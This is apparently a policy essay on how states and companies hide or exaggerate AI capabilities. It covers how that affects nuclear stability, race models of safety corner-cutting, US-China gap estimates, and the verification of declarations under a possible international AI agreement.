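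Horowitz mostly considers AI systems built for particular tasks, whereas Pimpale imagines AI that speeds up military engineering in general. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts expect. To show how much experts disagree, Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself. OpenAI's results of October 2026 came nine years after that survey. This is a reason not to rely on slow progress for safety, though it doesn't show that AI can find submarines.

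Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who wrote *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), emphasizes that AI can help states deceive as well as detect. A country with 100 missile launchers might add 900 decoys and use AI to make their movements and radio signals convincing. An attacker that could not tell the decoys from the launchers would have to hit all 1,000 targets. But Hendrycks and colleagues list such a "fog of war machine" among the weapons that could undermine stability, because it could hide a state's intentions as well as its forces.

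If Pimpale is right, a leader should be very careful about showing a large lead. Pimpale notes that a lagging state can expand its arsenal or interfere with the leader's AI, but that interference works only before the leader has trained sufficiently capable models. The lagging state might also start preparing to launch on warning long before the leader has built its satellites and interceptors. Hiding the lead could delay these reactions, but it would also prevent the leader from negotiating limits on the weapons its rival fears most.

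If Geist is right that deception can keep up with detection, showing a lead is safer, because a weaker state can still protect its nuclear forces. But the weaker state also has to believe that it can. Its generals might see an impressive American AI and assume that it could find their submarines, even if it could not. A leading state that wanted to avoid panic could show what its AI does in mathematics or medicine and leave its rivals confident that their forces are still hidden.

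Horowitz's main argument is that states confident in their second-strike forces have little reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems. States that feel vulnerable, perhaps including North Korea and Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate early warning or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Horowitz offers this as a prediction, because there is almost no evidence yet about how militaries will use modern AI in nuclear systems.

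By this reasoning, revealing AI that can track submarines might frighten a rival into making its nuclear forces more dangerous. The United States kept quiet about tracking Soviet submarines in the 1960s to preserve its advantage, and if Horowitz is right, its silence may also have kept Soviet leaders calmer. But a government that learned during a crisis that its submarines had been visible for years would have little time to move them, and might be tempted to use its missiles before it lost them.

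## How hidden and exaggerated capabilities affect an AI race

A state that thinks its rival has better AI is more likely to speed up its own program than to attack. Speeding up can be dangerous too, because a developer can go faster by skipping safety work, and how much it skips depends partly on how close it believes its rival is. Two mathematical models, neither of which uses data from AI programs, show how that belief affects the risk of disaster.

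### Two models of a technology race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

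When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on the gap Δ between it and the second team:

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same level of safety. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
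|---|---|---|---|
| **High enmity (*e* = 1), skill matters most (*μ* = 2)** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Lower enmity (*e* = 0.5), cutting corners matters more (*μ* = 0.5)** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, because a team that can't tell whether it is weak has less reason to take risks. Knowing the rival's capability increases the risk in the top row and reduces it in the bottom row.

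In this model the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states compete, and a state whose score is *d* higher than its rival's wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)).

The number *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

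Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race, because the follower has little hope of winning and the leader can be more careful. If they learn they are close, they cut corners on safety to get ahead. In the example the paper plots, openness is safer than secrecy when the parameter *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

The paper links decisiveness to how well researchers understand what they are building. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of success, and secrecy and spending had both grown. By this reasoning, states would be more open early in a race than near its end. But the model assumes that both sides know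 how decisive the race is, and nobody knows this for AI.

The paper illustrates its results with four hand-picked cases, so they don't test its model. It also cites a 2021 model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous, the opposite of the result from the simple formula above.

### How a false belief changes safety

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams' beliefs are correct, but their formula can also show what happens when the leader is wrong. Suppose enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 1 and the follower's is 0.2. The follower loses nothing by taking no precautions, which would give it a score of 0.2. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of 0.8 and still narrowly win.

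If the leader wrongly believes that the follower's capability is 0.8, it thinks the gap is only 0.2 and cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.2. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat safety (*s*) as an investment, so in their terms the leader invests a quarter as much in it. The leader would have won without this cut, which raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%.

| Real gap | Gap the leader believes in | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
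|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | 0.8 | 0.8 | Leader | 20% |
| **0.8** | 0.2 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| **0.2** | 0.2 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| **0.2** | 0.8 | 0.8 | Follower | 40% or more |

In the bottom row, the follower has hidden its strength, so the leader underestimates it. The leader's score is 0.2, so a follower with a capability of 0.8 that knows it has been underestimated can win with a safety level just under 0.6. The race is then safer than if the leader had known the truth, but the leader loses. If the follower doesn't know it has been underestimated, it may take no precautions, which makes disaster certain.

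In this example, a follower gains nothing by exaggerating its capabilities, because it still loses the race and the leader becomes more reckless. It gains a great deal by concealing its progress. Real states may exaggerate for reasons the model leaves out, such as deterring an attack.

### Exaggeration can discourage a rival or start a sprint

A leader might exaggerate its lead in the hope that its rival will give up. Whether this works depends partly on how much the rival would lose by coming second. Suppose competing costs the follower 20% of what it would gain by winning, so it should compete only if its chance of winning is above 20%. With a decisiveness of 6, a follower whose score is 0.1 behind has a 35% chance and should compete. If the leader convinced the follower that the gap was 0.3, the follower would put its chance at 14% and think it better to quit. But if the stakes were four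 times as high, the same cost would be only 5% of the gain, and the follower would compete either way. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave the option of quitting out of their model and suggest it for future work.

A state that thinks its rival is far ahead may stay out of a race or build more. Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but have not joined a race that they would enter far behind. However, that gap was real rather than exaggerated, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also rewarded them for staying out. When Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet Union's missile capabilities, the United States built more missiles instead of giving up.

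Even an honest demonstration of a capability can lead a close rival to speed up its own program. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority, partly because the United States underestimated Soviet progress. He made it urgent after Sputnik's launch, and the first American satellite reached orbit within four months of that launch.

A government can also be wrong about whether its rival is racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone 3, racing together 2, and holding back while the other races 0. If a state sees a 20% chance that its rival is racing, holding back is worth 3.2 on average and racing 2.8. At 40%, holding back is worth 2.4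 and racing 2.6. A false report that raises the estimate from 20% to 40% can therefore start a race that neither state wanted. The argument fails if a state prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, because it would then race whatever it believed about its rival.

There is a little evidence of this effect in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if Americans insist that it is. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. That is one person's account, and it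 does not show that any Chinese laboratory changed its plans.

### Concealment can cause complacency or worst-case planning

If a rival hides its position, the leader has to guess the gap between them. Suppose the leader in the earlier example thinks gaps of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely. A safety level of 0.2 wins in both cases but avoids disaster only 20% of the time, so it is worth 0.2. A safety level of 0.8 wins half the time and then avoids disaster 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.4. The leader therefore chooses the safer level, and would switch to 0.2 only if it thought there was more than a 75% chance that the gap was small.

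Governments that consider defeat worse than disaster will plan for the worst much sooner. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity this strong but leave it out of their model. Some scientists and officials felt roughly this way about Nazi Germany.

### The fear of a German atomic bomb

During the Second World War, the United States did not know how much progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb. German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale program, but wartime secrecy hid this. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the uncertainty helped persuade the American government to favor speed over safety. By 1944 the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, was costing 0.4% of American national income.

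The best-known safety concern came from the physicist Edward Teller, who feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Teller privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that such a disaster was improbable, but Teller and others remained worried until after the first test.

Albert Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one. (Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as a letter to President Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died in 1945 and their source is a 1947 Newsweek article.) Einstein's regret suggests that fear of Germany mattered to some of the project's early supporters.

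Fear of a German bomb doesn't explain all the risks the project took, however. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb that July. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose. By then the United States was still fighting Japan, and a large organization was close to finishing its work. Correcting a false belief about a rival may therefore come too late to slow a program.

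South Africa's concealment of its nuclear program had a calmer result. The country assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without openly testing or announcing them. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit this secrecy with avoiding a race. But South Africa's neighbors were unable to build nuclear weapons, so they might not have raced even if they had known.

### The surprise over DeepSeek

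DeepSeek's January 2025 reasoning model is the clearest recent case of a rival's AI surprising the United States. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of the company before its success wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks.

Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told a conference in June 2025 that her team had briefed senior officials before releasing its first reasoning model. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI told the officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, and DeepSeek caught up about five months later, within the predicted range. Mulligan said the surprise was that the first laboratory to catch up was Chinese.

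DeepSeek is weak evidence about concealment, because the company published its model and described its method. The Americans seem to have been watching the wrong competitors, and they drew different lessons from the surprise. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said it showed that President Trump had been right to revoke the Biden administration's executive order on AI. Sacks was using the shock to argue for fewer rules, as the race models would predict when a leader discovers that its rival is close. But Trump had revoked the order on the same day that DeepSeek released the model, so DeepSeek did not cause that decision.

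Within 18 months, American officials and AI leaders had grown complacent again. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that they had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Then, in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in a test of building web pages and other interfaces.

Confidence in a lead can also make a government more willing to be careful. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reports that in the weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, American officials delayed the newest models because they feared that hackers would misuse them. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could hold useful talks on AI with China "because we are in the lead", according to The Cipher Brief. If officials come to believe the lead has gone, they will find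 both the delays and the talks harder to defend.

### Claims of hidden Chinese AI

In 2025, some of the most specific claims about hidden Chinese AI concerned hardware. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that DeepSeek had relied partly on American chips it was not supposed to have. The intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, listed 207 AI data centers in China and reported that some had military ties. This suggests outsiders can map much of China's hardware, but a list of data centers doesn't show what the best models running in them can do.

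In 2026 the security expert Carlos Perez said that China ran models that were not public. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". Neither offered evidence of a particular model. In the same article Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, replied that China lacked the advanced chips and data to compete with the best American models.

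Measurements of public models put China some months behind the United States. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, estimated a gap of about eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months. According to CAISI, the test results DeepSeek chose to publish implied a gap of only about two months.

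Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can prepare for a public test, and strong models score close together on an easy one. A gap in scores also doesn't measure a gap in time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent, which could still correspond to several months of research.

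Estimates for hacking ability also vary. The AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months came from 70 tests of narrow skills, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The gap was somewhat longer on tasks that required a long attack. CAISI also tested Kimi K3 after it appeared, but based its estimate of the model's hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks, so the uncertainty was wide. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months.

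All these comparisons miss the models that either country has not released. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that American companies keep their best systems private for months. If the public gap is *G* months, American developers hold their best models back for *u* months and Chinese developers for *c* months, the real gap is

*G* + *u* − *c*.

CAISI puts released Chinese models eight months behind American ones. If American developers held models back for four months before release and Chinese developers for one, the real gap would be 11 months. China would be level only if its developers held models back eight months longer than American developers do.

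Chinese companies seem unlikely to hide their best models for long. Dozens of them compete with each other, and one that withheld its best model for most of a year would lose customers. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress, reports that China's leading laboratories have, with some exceptions, published details of their models. A secret state laboratory would not face the same commercial pressure, but it would need a great many chips, and Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralize computing power. A hidden system for a narrow purpose, such as attacking one kind of network, is more plausible because it would need far fewer chips.

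Public measurements also do not show what China could achieve without American models to copy. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese developers stay a few months behind because they train on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation. If so, China can follow American developers quickly but may struggle to overtake them. The institute is an advocacy group, and a steady gap could have other causes, such as the time researchers need to reproduce new methods.

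Finally, the tests are a poor measure of military strength. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months hardly matters in war, because armed forces take years to absorb new AI.

### Who gains from overstating a rival

Companies can cite a foreign threat when asking for money or opposing regulation. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash program to build AI that matches human intelligence. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

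Defense contractors gain in a similar way. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Wang's company, Scale AI, received a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

Military services can use the same threat to ask for larger budgets, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when asking technology companies to work with the military. The Pentagon's request for AI funding then rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The increase may have been justified, since AI was also improving quickly.

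Politicians can use a rival's progress to justify policies they already favor, and a company that wants a subsidy will say that China is catching up. The China scholar Samm Sacks told Transformer it was widely understood in Washington that almost any proposal can succeed if its backers link it to China. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to stay ahead of China. The Trump administration relaxed some of those restrictions, and David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips. Politicians sometimes gain from understating a rival too. A president who wants credit for American leadership will say that the country is ahead, as Trump has.

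Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats. But a motive to exaggerate does not make a warning false, and Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China sincerely believe their own warnings. A government can give less weight to a company's warning and still check it against independent tests.

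### When alarm is justified

People who warn about China can reply that skeptics have repeatedly underestimated AI. In 2023, for example, Emery-Xu and colleagues cautioned against "media hype" about language models because experts thought transformative AI was still decades away. They cited a survey that gave AI a 50% chance of surpassing people at all job tasks by 2060. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that put a similar milestone at 2047, and note that many people now expect it within a decade.

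Governments have underestimated foreign progress as well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that China and Japan had closed in on the best American models faster than intelligence agencies had expected. The British measurements also show the gap in hacking ability narrowing between 2025 and the summer of 2026. Analysts who dismissed every warning as lobbying would have missed this change.

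A government might also prepare for a hidden Chinese lead that it considers unlikely, just as Washington prepared for hundreds of Soviet missiles. Building unneeded missiles mostly wasted money, but rushing to build AI unnecessarily could cause the disaster described in both models. Some preparations, such as repairing software flaws, protect a country against a hidden foreign model without making its own laboratories hurry.

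A state can also judge correctly how fast AI is improving but misjudge who is ahead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes CAISI's record of models' hacking ability since early 2025, in which American and Chinese models both improve steadily but the Chinese models stay behind throughout.

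## How concealment and exaggeration corrupt declarations under an AI agreement

Outsiders struggle to measure a secret AI program, so most proposals for an international agreement ask governments to report on themselves. In a declaration, a party to the agreement formally reports what it holds or does. Verification is how the other parties check whether the declaration is true and complete. No international agreement yet requires governments to declare their AI programs, so the evidence comes from proposals, a formal model and older arms agreements.

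Under-declaration, or reporting less than one has, hides forbidden work from inspectors. Over-declaration, or reporting more than one has, is also harmful, though less obviously, because it can distort the limits an agreement sets and makes honest parties look like cheats.

### What parties would declare

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies and governments declare which large groups of AI chips they own and what they use them for. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips, or the work that thousands of chips can do over several months. The declarations would cover models, training data and code, and special hardware would check the declarations without revealing this material to rivals. A party could still describe a training run falsely, run an undeclared job on declared chips, or leave a whole data center off the list.

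The table shows whether parties are more likely to conceal or exaggerate each of five things they might declare. These are judgments about incentives, because there are no declarations to study.

| Declared item | Likelier fault | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Under-declaration | Chips missing from the list can do forbidden work, though a party may overstate its stock before a cut |
| **Data centers** | Under-declaration, especially of military sites | A declaration gives rivals an address to attack |
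| **Training runs** | Under-declaration of forbidden runs, over-declaration of permitted ones | Overstating permitted work accounts for the chip time that forbidden work used |
| **Test results** | Under-declaration if the agreement limits capability, over-declaration if the party wants to deter | The same score can break a rule and impress a rival |
| **Research programs** | Under-declaration | Research needs few chips and leaves little for outsiders to see |

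A data center's owner can conceal a forbidden training run by exaggerating how much computing its permitted work used. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, which makes 1 million chip-days. Permitted work takes 600,000 of them and a forbidden training run takes the other 400,000. If the owner declares that the permitted work took all 1 million, the declared total matches the total used. To catch this, inspectors would have to rerun some of the declared work and measure how much computing it needs.

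### Why a party would claim too much

Deterrence is the most obvious motive for exaggeration. A government that has overstated its AI capabilities would expose the bluff by filing an accurate declaration, at least if its rivals can read it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) mention in a footnote to *Verification for International AI Governance* that checks might inadvertently reveal that a state has been bluffing about its power. Such a state might inflate its declaration to match its earlier claims, or refuse to join the agreement.

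A party can also overstate its holdings to raise the baseline for cuts. Suppose an agreement requires each party to halve its stock of AI chips. A party with 100,000 chips should give up 50,000, but if it declares 150,000, it can keep 75,000 and give up only 25,000. Inspectors who count the chips will notice the shortfall unless the party fills it with borrowed or obsolete chips.

A government may exaggerate a program in order to trade it away. It could declare a research program that has already failed, then offer to close it if its rival closes one that works. The rival would have to know a lot about the research to realize that it was getting nothing.

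Finally, a party can use up inspections by declaring false sites. If inspectors visit 10 sites a year, chosen at random, and a party declares 20, each site has a 50% chance of a visit in any year and a 13% chance of going three years without one. If the party adds 20 empty buildings to the list, the chance of going three years without a visit rises to 42%.

### A documented case from Nepal

The clearest documented case of over-declaration comes from Nepal's peace process, not a treaty between states. After a ceasefire in 2006, a United Nations (UN) mission monitored the weapons and fighters of the Maoist rebels and the national army. The UN's *Report of the Secretary-General on the request of Nepal* (2009) describes this mandate.

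In May 2009 a Nepalese television channel broadcast a video of the Maoist leader, Pushpa Kamal Dahal, talking to his fighters in a camp. Nepalnews' *Video shows Dahal admitting real strength of PLA not more than 8,000* (2009) reports that he put the force's real strength at 7,000 to 8,000, although the party had reported 35,000 before the UN began its checks. His motive was to set a higher baseline, since he said in the video that if the party had given the real number, the UN would have verified only about 4,000 fighters.

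The UN's checks removed some of the exaggeration. *Nepal Maoists say they recruited 23,000 rebels after truce* reports that the UN mission counted just over 32,000 people in the camps and verified just over 19,000, after screening out children and people who had joined since the ceasefire. If the true number was 7,500, the mission rejected about 13,000 people and still accepted about 11,500 too many.

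The true number remains disputed. Maoist politicians confirmed that the video was authentic, and subtracting the 23,000 recruits in the headline from the 32,000 would leave about 9,000, close to Dahal's figure. But he was speaking to his own fighters and may have been boasting about how well he had fooled everyone. Sarkar reports in *Nepal PM defends leaked tape, says he has over 100,000 fighters* that Dahal defended himself after the broadcast by claiming more than 100,000 fighters.

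The discovery didn't lead quickly to a new count. A UN official told a victims' group that the mission had applied criteria set by political consensus and would need a new consensus to verify the fighters again, according to The Himalayan Times' *Maoist victims cry for fresh PLA count* (2009). *Nepal im Überblick* (Döhne, 2009) reports that the World Bank suspended support payments for the nearly 20,000 former fighters in the camps shortly after the video appeared. This penalized them whether or not they had taken part in the deception.

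Under an AI agreement, a declaration of chips would be harder to pad than a rebel army's list of fighters, because a rebel army can find extra recruits in a few weeks, whereas a government can't easily find 100,000 extra AI chips. But a claim about research staff or planned projects would be nearly as easy to pad as the list of fighters.

### Possession can be shown, absence can only be searched for

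If a government declares 50,000 chips at a site, inspectors can ask to count them. Its claim to have no other chips is harder to verify, because finding none in 100 buildings doesn't rule out chips in another. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. AI capabilities pose the same problem as nuclear weapons. A state can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but no single test can prove that it has none.

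Inspectors can narrow their search by accounting for a resource in limited supply, such as AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does this with estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million untraced. That is about 5% of the total, enough to fill ten data centers with 100,000 chips each. Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that held just 15% of the chips.

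Physical searches work best on large sites. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site that draws a tenth of that power can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one that draws a hundredth fits in a 12-meter shipping container. In one test on satellite images, a computer program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, though the sample included only four of those.

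Those figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that if a state actively conceals its sites, searchers can't rule out that it has one with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

A state might hide its chips under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that this is possible but unlikely. The main difficulty is repairs. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Technicians would have to raise a sealed capsule from the seabed to reach a faulty cable inside it. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would more probably build underground or disguise the site as an ordinary industrial building.

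Research is even easier to hide than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models using less computing power than eight H100s provide. A million missing chips could equip 125,000 laboratories of that size. But many promising ideas fail at a larger scale, so researchers in a secret laboratory would eventually want more chips to test them.

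### When reassuring a rival exposes a state to attack

More intrusive inspections could reduce this uncertainty, but they might also show a rival how to win a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

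In their model, one state can arm secretly and the other monitors it. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret program succeeds in one round, *G* the gain if it does, and *k* the cost of trying. The chance that monitors catch a program that has not yet succeeded is *τ*. If the state is caught or the program succeeds, which its rival notices at once, the state loses the benefits of the agreement, *S*. Leaving out the discount for delay, the state complies if

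[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *G* is 10, *k* is 0.2 and *S* is 2. The state then complies if monitors would catch it cheating at least a third of the time. Suppose also that checks that would catch it more than half the time would reveal so much that its rival would prefer to attack. Any detection rate between a third and a half then supports an agreement. If the rival would already prefer to attack at a rate of a quarter, no rate works, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

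Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond whether a state was complying, the states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Thorough enough inspections would expose cheating at once, and neither side would lose anything by allowing them.

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit their argument. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad arms limits required, fearing that inspectors would discover its weaknesses. France insisted on inspections because it had no other way to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq partly because he believed the United States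 would use what they learned to overthrow him.

An AI inspection could expose the location of a data center, the models inside it and the work the armed forces do there. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites in open societies, where fewer secrets are kept near whatever the agreement limits. By this reasoning, a classified AI program is among the hardest to inspect safely. Its owner may also fear that declaring a data center's location will invite sabotage. Baker and colleagues are less worried about declaring where chips are, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

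Technology might make the choice less severe. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that would let inspectors monitor chips closely without learning exactly where they are. Harack (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing anyone's secrets. But much of this equipment doesn't exist yet, and a government would have to trust that its rival had not tampered with it.

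In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can lead adversaries to make agreements they would otherwise avoid. Some of these agreements rely on light monitoring and others on intensive verification.

Hiding the addresses and the models would not help a government that has exaggerated its AI capabilities, because it fears that inspectors will discover how much it really has, which is what they came to check. As in Baliga and Sjöström's model, revealing that it has less than it claimed could invite an attack.

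### How bluffing makes an alarm less useful

A government that declares more chips than it has can look to inspectors exactly like one that is cheating by hiding some. If it declares 50,000 chips and inspectors find 40,000, it may have invented the other 10,000 to impress its rivals or moved them to a secret site.

Suppose, for illustration, that one party in ten cheats, and that checks raise an alarm for 70% of cheats and 5% of compliant parties. Among 1,000 parties, the checks would correctly flag 70 of the 100 cheats and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 compliant parties, so a flagged party would have a 61% chance of being a cheat.

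Now suppose that some compliant parties bluff about their strength, which raises the alarm rate for compliant parties to 15%.

| | Little bluffing | More bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarms from 100 cheats** | 70 | 70 |
| **Alarms from 900 compliant parties** | 45 | 135 |
| **Chance that an alarm means cheating** | 61% | 34% |

The checks still catch cheats as well as before, but an alarm now probably comes from a compliant party. If every bluff raises an alarm, this happens when only about one compliant party in ten bluffs.

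If governments impose sanctions only when cheating is more likely than not, they will act on an alarm in the first case but not in the second. Cheats also gain an excuse. A party that has moved 10,000 chips to a secret site can claim that it only exaggerated, and it might accept some embarrassment to avoid a harsher punishment.

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this problem. Its monitors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state, so an alarm always proves cheating. Baker and colleagues allow for ambiguous findings. They suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, require a temporary halt to the work or impose partial penalties. A state that is complying but has exaggerated its capabilities could admit the truth privately when asked for clarification, if the inspectors were willing to keep its secret.

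### Which methods catch which fault

Scher's June 2026 catalog lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research. Eight target covert projects, twelve target declared organizations and five target declared chips. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. The table combines these 28 with methods from the 2025 proposals. Those proposals focus on hidden and forbidden work, so the column on inflated claims is inferred from how each method works.

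| Method | Does it catch hidden projects? | Does it catch inflated claims? |
|---|---|---|
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Yes, if someone involved talks | Yes, since staff may know that a claimed project is not real |
| **Intelligence gathering and search warrants** | Yes, given a good lead | Sometimes, for example by finding an empty building |
| **Sting operations** | Occasionally | No |
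| **Satellites and electricity records** | Mainly large sites | Sometimes, since an idle site uses little power |
| **Monitoring chip design and production** | Indirectly, by limiting the supply of chips | Yes, for numbers of chips |
| **Chip security features, network taps and power sensors** | Only hidden work on declared chips | Yes, for chips and their use |
| **Reviews of training, data and AI use on declared chips** | Only if the project borrows those chips | Yes, for training runs |
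| **Auditors, code review, monitored workplaces and records** | Only inside declared organizations | Yes, for research programs |
| **Outside tests of models** | Only if testers get the model | Yes, for test results |
| **Lie detectors, signed statements and advance review of research** | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| **Leaders' appeals, staff training, approved-model lists and limits on the spread of AI** | No | No |

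The methods in the last row may still prevent violations. Scher says that five of the 28 methods, including appeals by leaders and training for researchers, are not verification in the usual sense.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most effective at finding covert projects. Governments could pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant from a secret state program would risk much more than a career, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the person's family as well. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) proposes protecting insiders by leaving other possible explanations for how the information got out. A small, loyal team might still never produce an informant.

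A tip is more useful if inspectors can act on it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member government can request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and the host government has no right to refuse. No government has ever used this power, which suggests that a right to inspect doesn't guarantee inspections. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would share declarations and inspection results with the parties' intelligence services. Its precedents include the cases of undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea, in which intelligence from member states helped the International Atomic Energy Agency.

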